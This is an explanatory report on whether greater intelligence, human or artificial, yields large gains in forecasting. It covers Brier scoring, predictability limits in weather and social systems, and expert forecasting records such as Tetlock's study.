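# Does general intelligence give a large advantage in forecasting and real-world problem-solving?

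## The question, the argument, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting means estimating how likely future events are, usually as a probability that someone can later check against what happened. In psychology, general intelligence is the ability that explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers who study judgement have long asked whether more of it leads to much better forecasts and much better results in practical work, and the question has come up again in debates about AI. Some writers expect machines far more intelligent than people to be far more effective too, while others think the world is too unpredictable for that.

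In late 2026, people were betting on whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its benchmark interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point at its meeting of 26 and 27 January 2027. One place to bet was Polymarket, a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. On 21 November the price for a January rise was 47%, according to The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Fall to 47%* (2026). Eleven days later it was 63.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Fed January Hike Odds Jump to 63.5%* (2026). It had gone up 9 points in a day, and the newspaper could find no reason for the jump.

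The minutes of the October meeting are public, and they show that almost all participants judged further increases likely to be appropriate. A much cleverer forecaster might interpret the minutes better, know how each member voted in similar conditions, and have a better model of inflation. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) credits AI systems with roughly this kind of advantage, because they do in half an hour research that would take the writer a week. But in early December the next US inflation figures were still unpublished, and the committee had not yet held its December or January meetings, so no forecaster could read the figures or the records of those meetings. On some questions, the crowd's forecast also leaves little room for improvement. By 6 December the same market put the chance of a December rise at 97%, according to The Rio Times' *Key Market Events for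 the Week of December 7–11, 2026* (2026), so unless the crowd was badly wrong, a better forecaster could improve on it by at most three percentage points.

### What counts as general intelligence

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adopts a definition of intelligence from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition makes a more intelligent agent more successful by stipulation, so it can't be used to test whether intelligence helps. Sotala also cites a 1997 statement, signed by 52 psychologists, that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Psychologists can test these abilities without looking at how a person's forecasts or projects turn out, so this definition leaves the question open. For AI systems, which human tests fit badly,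 this report uses "general intelligence" to mean broad competence across unrelated tasks.

General intelligence is different from education, subject expertise and a good forecasting record, though the four are easy to confuse. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) treated them separately in a study of 743 volunteers who forecast world events for two years in a tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency. All of the volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds of the entrants had some postgraduate training. The researchers measured intelligence with abstract pattern puzzles, short problems with a tempting wrong answer, and some arithmetic. They measured knowledge with true-or-false quizzes on current affairs, with items such as whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. They measured track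 record by the accuracy of the forecasts. If distinguished professors forecast badly, that counts against education and expertise as aids to forecasting, but it is weak evidence about intelligence, because the people who beat them may have been just as intelligent.

### The argument for modest advantages

The case against a large advantage has four premises:

1. Many important outcomes have a predictability ceiling, a best accuracy that anyone could reach with the information anyone can get.
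2. Above a moderate level, more education and more intelligence add little accuracy.
3. The best forecasters are already near the ceiling.
4. Practical success depends either on prediction or on constraints that reasoning cannot remove.

Therefore much greater intelligence, human or artificial, would bring only modest advantages in the world.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that a task can leave little room above human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. They call the hard case a "low ceiling" and argue that it includes predicting the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. They add that intelligence becomes much less useful without better predictions to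 plan on.

The idea of a threshold comes from research on expertise. Mellers and colleagues cite the psychologist Anders Ericsson for the view that, beyond a moderately high level of intelligence, what makes an expert is long and deliberate practice. As for the best forecasters being near the limit, the plainest statement is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They hold that error in forecasting geopolitical events, elections for example, is largely unavoidable and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They commit themselves to a prediction: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at this task, particularly people in teams with simple automated tools. They concede that the prediction is hard to make precise, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for well-known human failings. Narayanan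 and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is the thing to look at. What counts for them is power, the ability to modify one's environment, and modern humans owe theirs to knowledge and technology, since their brains differ little from those of their ancestors. (Somebody did have to think of the technology.)

The claim that prediction has a ceiling does little for the argument unless the best human forecasters are already close to it. Sotala, replying to earlier versions of the argument, observes that limits to prediction do not imply that humans are anywhere near them. If the ceiling is far above human performance, a machine could improve for a long time before the ceiling limited it. How close humans are is hard to test because nobody knows where the ceiling is. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*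 reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people from roughly the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament. That result would be expected if both groups were near a ceiling, but also if AI systems were passing the human level while still improving.

The threshold premise is open to doubt because it extrapolates. Even if accuracy hardly rises with intelligence among educated volunteers, it may rise a good deal outside their range of intelligence. The two alternatives in the last premise leave out work in which reasoning is itself the limiting factor, such as proving a theorem. If much valuable work is like that, the conclusion fails even if the other three premises are true.

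### Scoring a forecast

The size of a forecasting advantage is usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A trader who gives the January rate rise a 63.5% chance scores (0.635 − 1)², or about 0.13, if it happens, and 0.635², or about 0.40, if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

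Every Brier score from here on uses this scale of 0 to 1, but other sources use different scales. Papers from the Good Judgment Project, the team Mellers and colleagues belonged to, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2. Their average participant scored 0.30, while someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53. Halving these to match the scale here gives about 0.15 and 0.27. The even spread scores worse than 0.25 because some questions had more than two answers. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front of the score, so higher is better. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, has an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, as Epoch AI explains.

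Now suppose that an event has true probability p, in the sense that p is the best probability anyone could give from the available information, and that a forecaster says q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster has no influence on p(1 − p). It is the irreducible error, which remains for the best possible forecast from a given body of information. The other part, (q − p)², is the reducible error, and it vanishes only when q equals p, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report an honest probability. Suppose the true probability of the January rise is 0.7:

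| Forecast | Irreducible error | Reducible error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster gets an average score of 0.21 and someone who says 50% gets 0.25, so skill can improve on the 50% forecast by at most 0.04. Because errors are squared, moving from 50% to 60% improves the score by 0.03, while moving from 60% to 70% improves it by only 0.01. A small difference in scores is therefore poor evidence of a small difference in skill.

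Question difficulty can easily affect a Brier score more than forecasting errors do. Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that an error of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score whatever the true probability, whereas moving from events with a 10% chance to events with a 20% chance adds 0.07 to a perfect forecaster's expected score. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. Luck also affects scores. Hoessly simulated sets of 300 forecasts for events whose true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 to 1. Perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167, and forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points had a median of 0.179. But the middle 95% of results ran from 0.144 to 0.190 for the perfect forecasts and from 0.156 to 0.203 for the flawed ones. If two forecasters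 answer different questions, the worse one may therefore score better, even over 300 questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

Outside simulations nobody knows p, so analysts also split the score into parts that they can observe. They sort a forecaster's predictions into groups by the probability given, all the 70% forecasts together and so on, and count how often the events in each group happened. In MacKay's version, with the signs turned round so that lower is better,

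Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + miscalibration,

where f is the share of all the events that happened. That share is the base rate of the set; more generally, a base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the actual frequency in each group. A forecaster with good calibration has little of it: events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and f. It measures discrimination, or how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not.

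Three forecasters answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. The first says 50% every time. The second says 70% for half of the questions and 30% for the rest, and the third says 90% for half and 10% for the rest. Events happen at the rates each forecaster gives, so all three are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09, and the scores differ only because the forecasters differ in discrimination.

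A score of 0.09 is possible, despite the 0.21 floor for events with a 70% chance, because events that happen 70% of the time may not all be equally likely. A hundred of them could consist of 75 with a 90% chance and 25 with a 10% chance, and a forecaster with better information, or a better way of using it, can tell the two groups apart. The floor therefore depends on the information used, not on the events themselves. Much of the dispute about intelligence is over whether it can lower this floor. If greater intelligence only moves q closer to a fixed p, the best forecasters may have a hundredth or two left to gain. If it also helps them find evidence that others overlook, the floor drops and the gain could be several times as large.

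The score gives little credit for predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who always states the correct base rate b has an expected score of b(1 − b), and that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for failing to tell 40% chances from 60% chances. For events that happen one time in a hundred, b(1 − b) is 0.0099, so even a forecaster who foresaw every one with certainty would improve on the base rate by only 0.0099. Yet advance knowledge of a rare war or bank failure might be worth more than everything else the forecaster knew.

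### Three meanings of a large advantage

For events with a true probability of 0.7, an able forecaster who says 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster who says 70% has one of 0.21. Almost anyone would call that absolute difference in accuracy modest.

Skill can instead be measured as the share of the reducible error a forecaster removes. A forecast of 50% has 0.04 of reducible error. The able forecaster removes three quarters of it, and the perfect one removes all of it. This is the fairer measure of skill, but it requires an estimate of the best achievable score, and people who disagree about that score will disagree about the share.

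An advantage can also be large in competition. Suppose the able forecaster sells contracts at 60 cents that pay a dollar if the event happens. The perfect forecaster buys these contracts, which are worth 70 cents on average, for an expected return of 17%. MacKay explains Kelly betting, the standard rule for exploiting such an edge, which is to stake the fraction of one's money that maximises the expected logarithm of one's final wealth. Here the fraction is a quarter. After 100 independent bets of this kind, a typical bettor would have about nine times the starting sum, and all of the gain comes from a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score. This requires an opponent who keeps selling at 60 cents, and many decisions have no opponent. For example, a farmer choosing when to plant gains nothing if the neighbours are worse at predicting rain.

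## Why some outcomes cannot be predicted well

Nobody can usefully forecast whether it will rain on a particular field three weeks from now. The usual explanation is that weather is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Forecasters never measure the starting state perfectly, so the errors in their forecasts grow in the same way.

### Chaos and the forecast horizon

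Suppose that a measurement is wrong by a small amount δ and that the error grows at a rate λ per day, so that after t days it is δe^(λt). If the forecast is useful only while the error stays below some tolerance Δ, it stops being useful after about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

days, where ln is the natural logarithm. T is the forecast horizon. The growth rate λ is a property of the system, and Δ depends on what the forecast is for, which leaves δ as the only quantity a forecaster can improve. Because δ is inside a logarithm, large improvements in measurement bring small extensions of the horizon. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, and measuring a thousand times better adds (ln 1000)/λ, or about 20 days. A second thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the system's laws exactly and calculates without mistakes, so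 greater intelligence could lengthen this horizon only by reducing δ.

In some systems physics sets a minimum for δ. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, considers an idealised table where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. When they reach the next disk, the gap between them is at least (2 × 5)/2 = 5 times as wide. At that rate, 12 bounces multiply the gap by 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would grow to 2.4 cm, which is enough for one ball to hit the middle of a disk while the other misses it. Quantum mechanics prevents the initial error from being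 made much smaller, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

The calculation is sound, and a real table, with its slope and sprung bumpers, would be even harder to predict. A limit of 12 bounces is low, but it is far beyond what people can do. By the same arithmetic, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. That leaves room for a fourfold improvement, nearly all of which would have to come from finer machining and better cameras. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with such equipment might beat people at predicting the eighth bounce. Good players mostly avoid the problem by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable.

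Heninger and Johnson point out that in simple chaotic systems, one can often predict the statistics of the motion even when the motion itself is unpredictable. For example, a forecaster who cannot predict whether it will rain on 20 June can still say how often it rains in June. In more complex systems, even the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that a superintelligence might find patterns there that people have missed, though it could not recover the details lost to chaos.

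### Weather

Weather is the best-measured example of a limit to prediction, because meteorologists have issued forecasts and checked them every day for decades. The usual figure for the limit is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though people tend to credit it to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere and extrapolated from that rate.

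In 1969, Lorenz argued that weather forecasts have a horizon that no measurement can extend, whereas the simple formula would let a forecaster reach any horizon by measuring finely enough. The atmosphere moves on many scales at once, and errors in small features, such as single storm clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as cold fronts. The smaller the initial error, the faster it grows at first, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. Suppose the first tenfold improvement extends the forecast by five days, the next by two and a half, and so on, halving each time. An endless series of improvements would then add ten days in all.

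Weather forecasters have not reached this limit yet. Alley, Emanuel and Zhang (2019), in *Advances in weather prediction*, report that five-day forecasts had become as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980, and that useful forecasts reached nine or ten days ahead. A forecast counts as useful here if the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from normal conditions is at least 60%. The improvement since 1980 is about a day per decade, the same rate that Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found for the northern hemisphere in an earlier period. Alley and colleagues credit better observations, better models on faster computers, and better ways of combining the two.

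In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, Zhang and Emanuel (2019) ran high-resolution global models from almost identical starting states and watched the results diverge. They estimate that cutting today's errors in the starting data by a factor of ten would extend weather forecasts from the present ten days to as many as fifteen. Forecasts of small features like thunderstorms would improve much less. They conclude that there is probably a limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect data.

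A workshop presentation hosted by ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, estimates how far better data and better modelling could each extend weather forecasts. On its measure, which gives shorter times than the usual one, the centre's forecasts remain useful for 7 days. A perfect model with today's errors in the starting data would reach 8.5 days, and the intrinsic limit is 13. Perfect knowledge of how the atmosphere works would therefore add a day or two, while better knowledge of its present state would add another four or five. This is probably the most useful measurement for the argument about intelligence, because it quantifies what better modelling alone could achieve. However, it understates what better reasoning could do, because some of the improvement in starting data could come from cleverer use of existing observations from satellites and weather stations.

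In 2025, ECMWF began issuing weather forecasts from an AI system alongside those from its physics-based model. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI system's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables out to 15 days, and its rain forecasts give up to a day of extra warning. A day is roughly what forecasting used to gain from a decade of progress of all kinds. The AI system tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and the third and fourth weeks remain very hard to forecast. Models of this kind learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, so they improved on physics-based forecasting mainly by using existing records better.

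Researchers once had good reason to think that weather could not be forecast from past data alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that this would take 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate was based on searching the archive for a day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. Neural networks need far less data because they learn a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next. Anyone who estimates a predictability ceiling runs the same risk of treating the limits of one method as limits on what can be predicted.

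Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute much of the models' accuracy to what the training data leave out. Data with coarse time steps omit fast, small-scale motion, so a model can learn the average effect of that motion on large weather systems without reproducing its rapid error growth. They compared versions of the AI model Pangu-Weather that use different step lengths. The version with 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0. The same omission makes AI models unreliable for measuring the limit of predictability. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models on a single start date in June 2021 and found that they reproduced poorly the rapid early growth of very small errors, the process on which Lorenz's argument depends.

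This is a problem for a study that challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim ran forecasts from 732 start times in 2020 with GraphCast, an AI weather model. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, run with more precise arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data. The starting state also contained only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather it had to reproduce, which limited how much of that weather the method could encode in it. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz's followers believe.

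But they found these starting states by using the weather that followed, which no forecaster has on the day. The states also helped another model, Pangu-Weather, much less. They cut its error by at most 21%, on the fourth day, when they cut GraphCast's by 62%. Many of the adjustments must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by about as much. When they accepted changes to the starting state only if both models benefited, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%, so it may eventually be possible to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. The two-week limit for large weather patterns is less certain than it used to look, but nobody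 knows how to find the better starting states in advance.

### Songs, tweets and family lives

Social outcomes are also hard to predict because people respond to one another. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from chaos in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. Interactions can amplify or damp a disturbance, so researchers may know how a population responds to disturbances in general without knowing how large the next response will be.

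In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came close to rerunning history to see how much of a success was luck. On their website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without seeing what others had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, the same kind of audience and no downloads, so the songs' rankings could differ between worlds only through chance and through people following each other's choices.

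The charts differed widely between worlds. "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one and 40th in another. Downloads were also more unequal than among the isolated visitors, and both the inequality and the differences between worlds grew when the researchers listed the songs by popularity. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that the isolated visitors liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. But almost any result was possible for the large group in between, and even a forecaster who knew everything about the songs and the audience could have predicted only a range of outcomes. A website with obscure bands and free downloads is an artificial market, and a record company with a marketing budget might be able to influence which songs succeed. The experiment is still unusually good evidence of a limit on prediction, because the researchers observed the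 different outcomes directly instead of inferring them from failed predictions.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, put the idea into a simple model, in which success S is the sum of a part that depends on skill q and a part that is luck:

S = f(q) + ε.

"Skill" covers every stable advantage, including quality and an existing audience, and ε is random. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a set of predictions accounts for. It is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the forecaster always predicts the average. Let F be the share of the variation in success that remains among people or products with the same skill. A forecaster who knew everyone's skill perfectly would achieve R² = 1 − F. If equally good songs differ in popularity as much as songs in general do, F is 1 and knowing their quality does not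 help predict their popularity.

Martin and colleagues then tried to predict how often Twitter users would share a link, using only information available before anyone had shared it. They took 852 million tweets posted by 51 million users in February 2015, fitted their models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Information about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2, and adding the user's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set of tweets with complete information. The previous best was about 0.34, from a 2011 study by Hofman and Watts, two of the same researchers, and other colleagues. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the information together, and Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the remaining variation is luck.

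That inference is weaker than it looks, because the models' information about content was limited to features such as the website, the time of posting, a spam score and one of 100 topics, assigned from the words in the linked page's title. None of these would distinguish a good joke from a bad one. If the extra features contain little information, their failure to improve the predictions is weak evidence of how predictable the outcomes are.

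Their simulations avoid this difficulty because the researchers know everything about the simulated world. They built an artificial network of 7 million users, gave each product a fixed chance of spreading from one user to the next, and started the same product from the same user 1,000 times. When all products were equally infectious, perfect knowledge gave an R² of about 0.93 for settings that resembled Twitter. When infectiousness varied by 15% between products, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, because the more infectious products spread further and much more erratically. Errors in judging infectiousness also lowered R², in one case from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error rose from 20% to 30%. So no forecaster could remove all of the unpredictability. But how much would remain depends heavily on how much products vary, which nobody has measured on the real Twitter. The best actual result,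 0.48, could therefore be close to the highest possible R² or not much more than half of it.

Predictions about individual lives have been less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge (Salganik et al., 2020), 160 teams used data from a long-running American study of more than 4,000 families. They had almost 13,000 variables, collected between a child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance). The other four were whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

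The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark, an ordinary regression on four variables chosen by an expert, did nearly as well. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The choice of method also made little difference, and the families that one team got badly wrong were mostly ones the others got wrong too.

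### Better data and better reasoning

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. All that the Challenge could show, in their view, is that the outcomes are hard to predict from the information in that survey. Other researchers have begun to get better results from official records and from essays that children wrote about their own lives. Yan and Rahal break an outcome down roughly as follows:

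outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from better measurement + ε.

The measurement term covers mistakes in recording the outcome and missing or badly measured information about its causes. Only ε is truly random. Nobody can observe ε directly, so a researcher who finds a large error can't tell how much of it is randomness and how much comes from causes nobody has thought to measure. Yan and Rahal conclude that a practical limit to prediction is unknowable.

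They are right about the survey, and the Twitter study illustrates their point. Martin and colleagues deliberately left out everything that happens after a user posts a link. Forecasters who can watch the first shares do much better, just as a film's opening weekend helps predict its total takings. An hour after posting, the shares already reflect luck that could not have been predicted beforehand. Predictability also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal note that it is easier to predict whether someone will have a child than when.

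Their conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover every case. The limit in pinball follows from physics, and in Music Lab identical starting conditions led to different results. The first premise of the argument for modest advantages also still holds, because it refers to the information anyone can get, and nobody forecasting next year's evictions can use records that don't exist. However, the objection does change what the premise can support, because a ceiling measured with one set of data applies to that data and may rise when better data arrive.

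Yan and Rahal's breakdown also shows which errors matter for the debate about intelligence. If a new satellite halves the errors in the starting data, an average weather model improves along with the best one, so the improvement is not evidence that intelligence helps. A better model draws better conclusions from the same information, which a more intelligent forecaster should also be able to do. In the earlier example of events with a 70% chance, a forecaster who could tell the 90% cases from the 10% cases improved the Brier score by 0.12. An intelligent forecaster could achieve all of that improvement if telling the cases apart takes a careful reading of public documents, but none of it if the task requires an instrument that nobody has built.

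On this reading, the Fragile Families Challenge is stronger evidence against large gains from intelligence than an R² of 0.2 would be by itself. All 160 teams had the same data, so they were competing on reasoning alone, and they barely beat a regression on four variables. This isn't proof, however. The data had about three times as many variables as families, which makes it hard for any method to distinguish real patterns from coincidences, and the teams were all people using the statistical tools of their day. In weather forecasting, a new way of learning from the same records clearly improved on physics-based models that experts had developed for decades.

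The two kinds of error overlap in practice. A regression can't use a child's essay until someone converts it to numbers, so a system that can read the essay effectively gets new data from an existing file. A more intelligent forecaster would also have better ideas about what to measure next, but collecting those measurements would take longer. An analyst who worked out exactly which questions the survey should have asked would still need interviewers to visit a new set of nine-year-olds, and would then have to wait six years to learn what became of them.

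## How well highly educated experts forecast

The second premise of the argument for modest advantages is that more education and intelligence add little accuracy above a moderate level. Researchers have tested the claim about education by scoring the forecasts of people with doctorates and senior jobs. In the best-known study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

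### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* notes that they typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. Each question had three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, experts might predict whether a government would lose, hold or gain ground at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. They made about 28,000 predictions according to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), and more than 82,000 according to WNYC Studios. The larger figure probably counts the three probabilities in each answer separately.

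Tetlock compared the experts with a "chimp", which gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and with several mechanical rules. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists the book's scores on a measure where higher is better and the average expert scores zero. Foxes and hedgehogs are Tetlock's names for experts with two styles of thinking.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical time-series models | 0.07 |
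| Cautious extrapolation of each case's own past | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of each case's own past | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Chimp | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Rules using recent base rates | −0.025 and −0.045 |

Tetlock found that the average expert barely beat random guessing and did worse than rules that simply projected the past forward. Statistical models that predicted a quantity from earlier values of itself and of related quantities accounted for 47% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best human forecasters. Even the best experts therefore forecast these questions much less accurately than was possible, which is evidence against the common reading of Tetlock's results as showing that politics is unpredictable.

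Experts' qualifications did not predict how well they forecast. Overcoming Bias lists education, years of experience and access to classified information among the factors that had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that experts forecasting outside their specialty did about as well as the specialists. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that extra knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes add almost nothing beyond that.

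This is good evidence against a benefit from specialisation, but much weaker evidence against a benefit from education. The non-specialists were also experienced professionals, and it is hard to learn what a doctorate adds from a group in which most people have one. The economist Bryan Caplan emphasises in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, the only less educated group tested, did far worse than the experts and worse even than the chimp. Berkeley students are academically selected, so they probably did badly because they lacked knowledge of world affairs. Accuracy seems to rise steeply as people become well informed and then level off.

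Professional standing is an even poorer guide to accuracy than education. Of the background factors Tetlock studied, fame had the strongest link to accuracy, and the link was mildly negative. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock explained that a producer would rather book a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia than one who expects the status quo to continue. So the famous experts may have been overconfident before they were famous. *Rationality, superforecasting, and other psychometrics* (Leech, Yagudin and Grilo, 2023) cites a 2011 study by Burgman and colleagues in which experts' rankings of one another were also a poor guide to their performance.

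### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs and foxes, labels he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to many subjects and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes, who were more accurate, drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and were more willing to say "maybe". The gap between the two groups in the table is four times the gap between the average expert and the chimp.

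Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. When they were wrong, they revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Hedgehogs revised theirs by only 19% of that amount, and some became more confident in their original view. When events proved them right, however, hedgehogs made 80% of the prescribed revision and foxes 60%.

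Hedgehogs forecast worse in their own fields than outside them, while foxes did better in theirs. Tetlock's explanation, quoted on Isegoria, is that an expert who knows more facts has more material to support a pet theory. This finding complicates the claim that expertise adds nothing, because the average effect of expertise can be near zero if it helps some people and harms others.

Open-mindedness also made some forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some experts to assign probabilities to scenarios in which Canada did or didn't break up, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among the foxes, who found too many of the scenarios plausible. Even after the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1, their forecasts were worse than before the exercise and no better than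 the hedgehogs'.

### What the chimpanzee joke gets wrong

Newspapers summarised the study by saying that experts forecast about as well as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock used the joke too, but came to regret it. *Superforecasting*, by Tetlock and Gardner, explains that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. Results also differed between experts, with the foxes doing better than chance and the hedgehogs doing worse.

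Caplan (Econlib, 2005) complains that Tetlock's questions were hard by design. According to the appendix of Tetlock's book, questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. This excluded things experts know too well to discuss, such as whether France will invade Belgium next year. Caplan adds that the answer options made random guessing more accurate. Someone guessing at random about economic growth might say 400%, but Tetlock's random guesser, the "chimp", had to choose among three sensible ranges.

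Caplan is right that the study can't measure how much experts know in total. But as Collins points out, the extrapolation rules beat the average expert on the same questions. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap between foxes and hedgehogs either, because the gap remained after Tetlock adjusted for difficulty. Hard questions are also the right ones for testing whether intelligence helps, since even a far more intelligent forecaster couldn't improve on ordinary experts where they are already correct.

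### Economists, finance chiefs and social scientists

Economists have a poor record of forecasting recessions, despite having long runs of data. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts of annual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. In April of the year before, the average private-sector forecast showed a fall in output for only 5 of the 153 recessions. By October of the recession year, it showed a fall for 118. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost exactly as bad.

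The figure of 5 out of 153 makes the forecasts look worse than they were. Each forecast was a single number for growth, and a forecaster can see a serious risk of recession and still expect growth on average. For example, with a 30% chance of −3% and a 70% chance of +3%, expected growth is 0.3 × (−3) + 0.7 × 3 = 1.2%. The early forecasts were also somewhat informative. When economists predicted a fall in output at that stage, they were right 5 times out of 13, or 38%, which is about three times the base rate.

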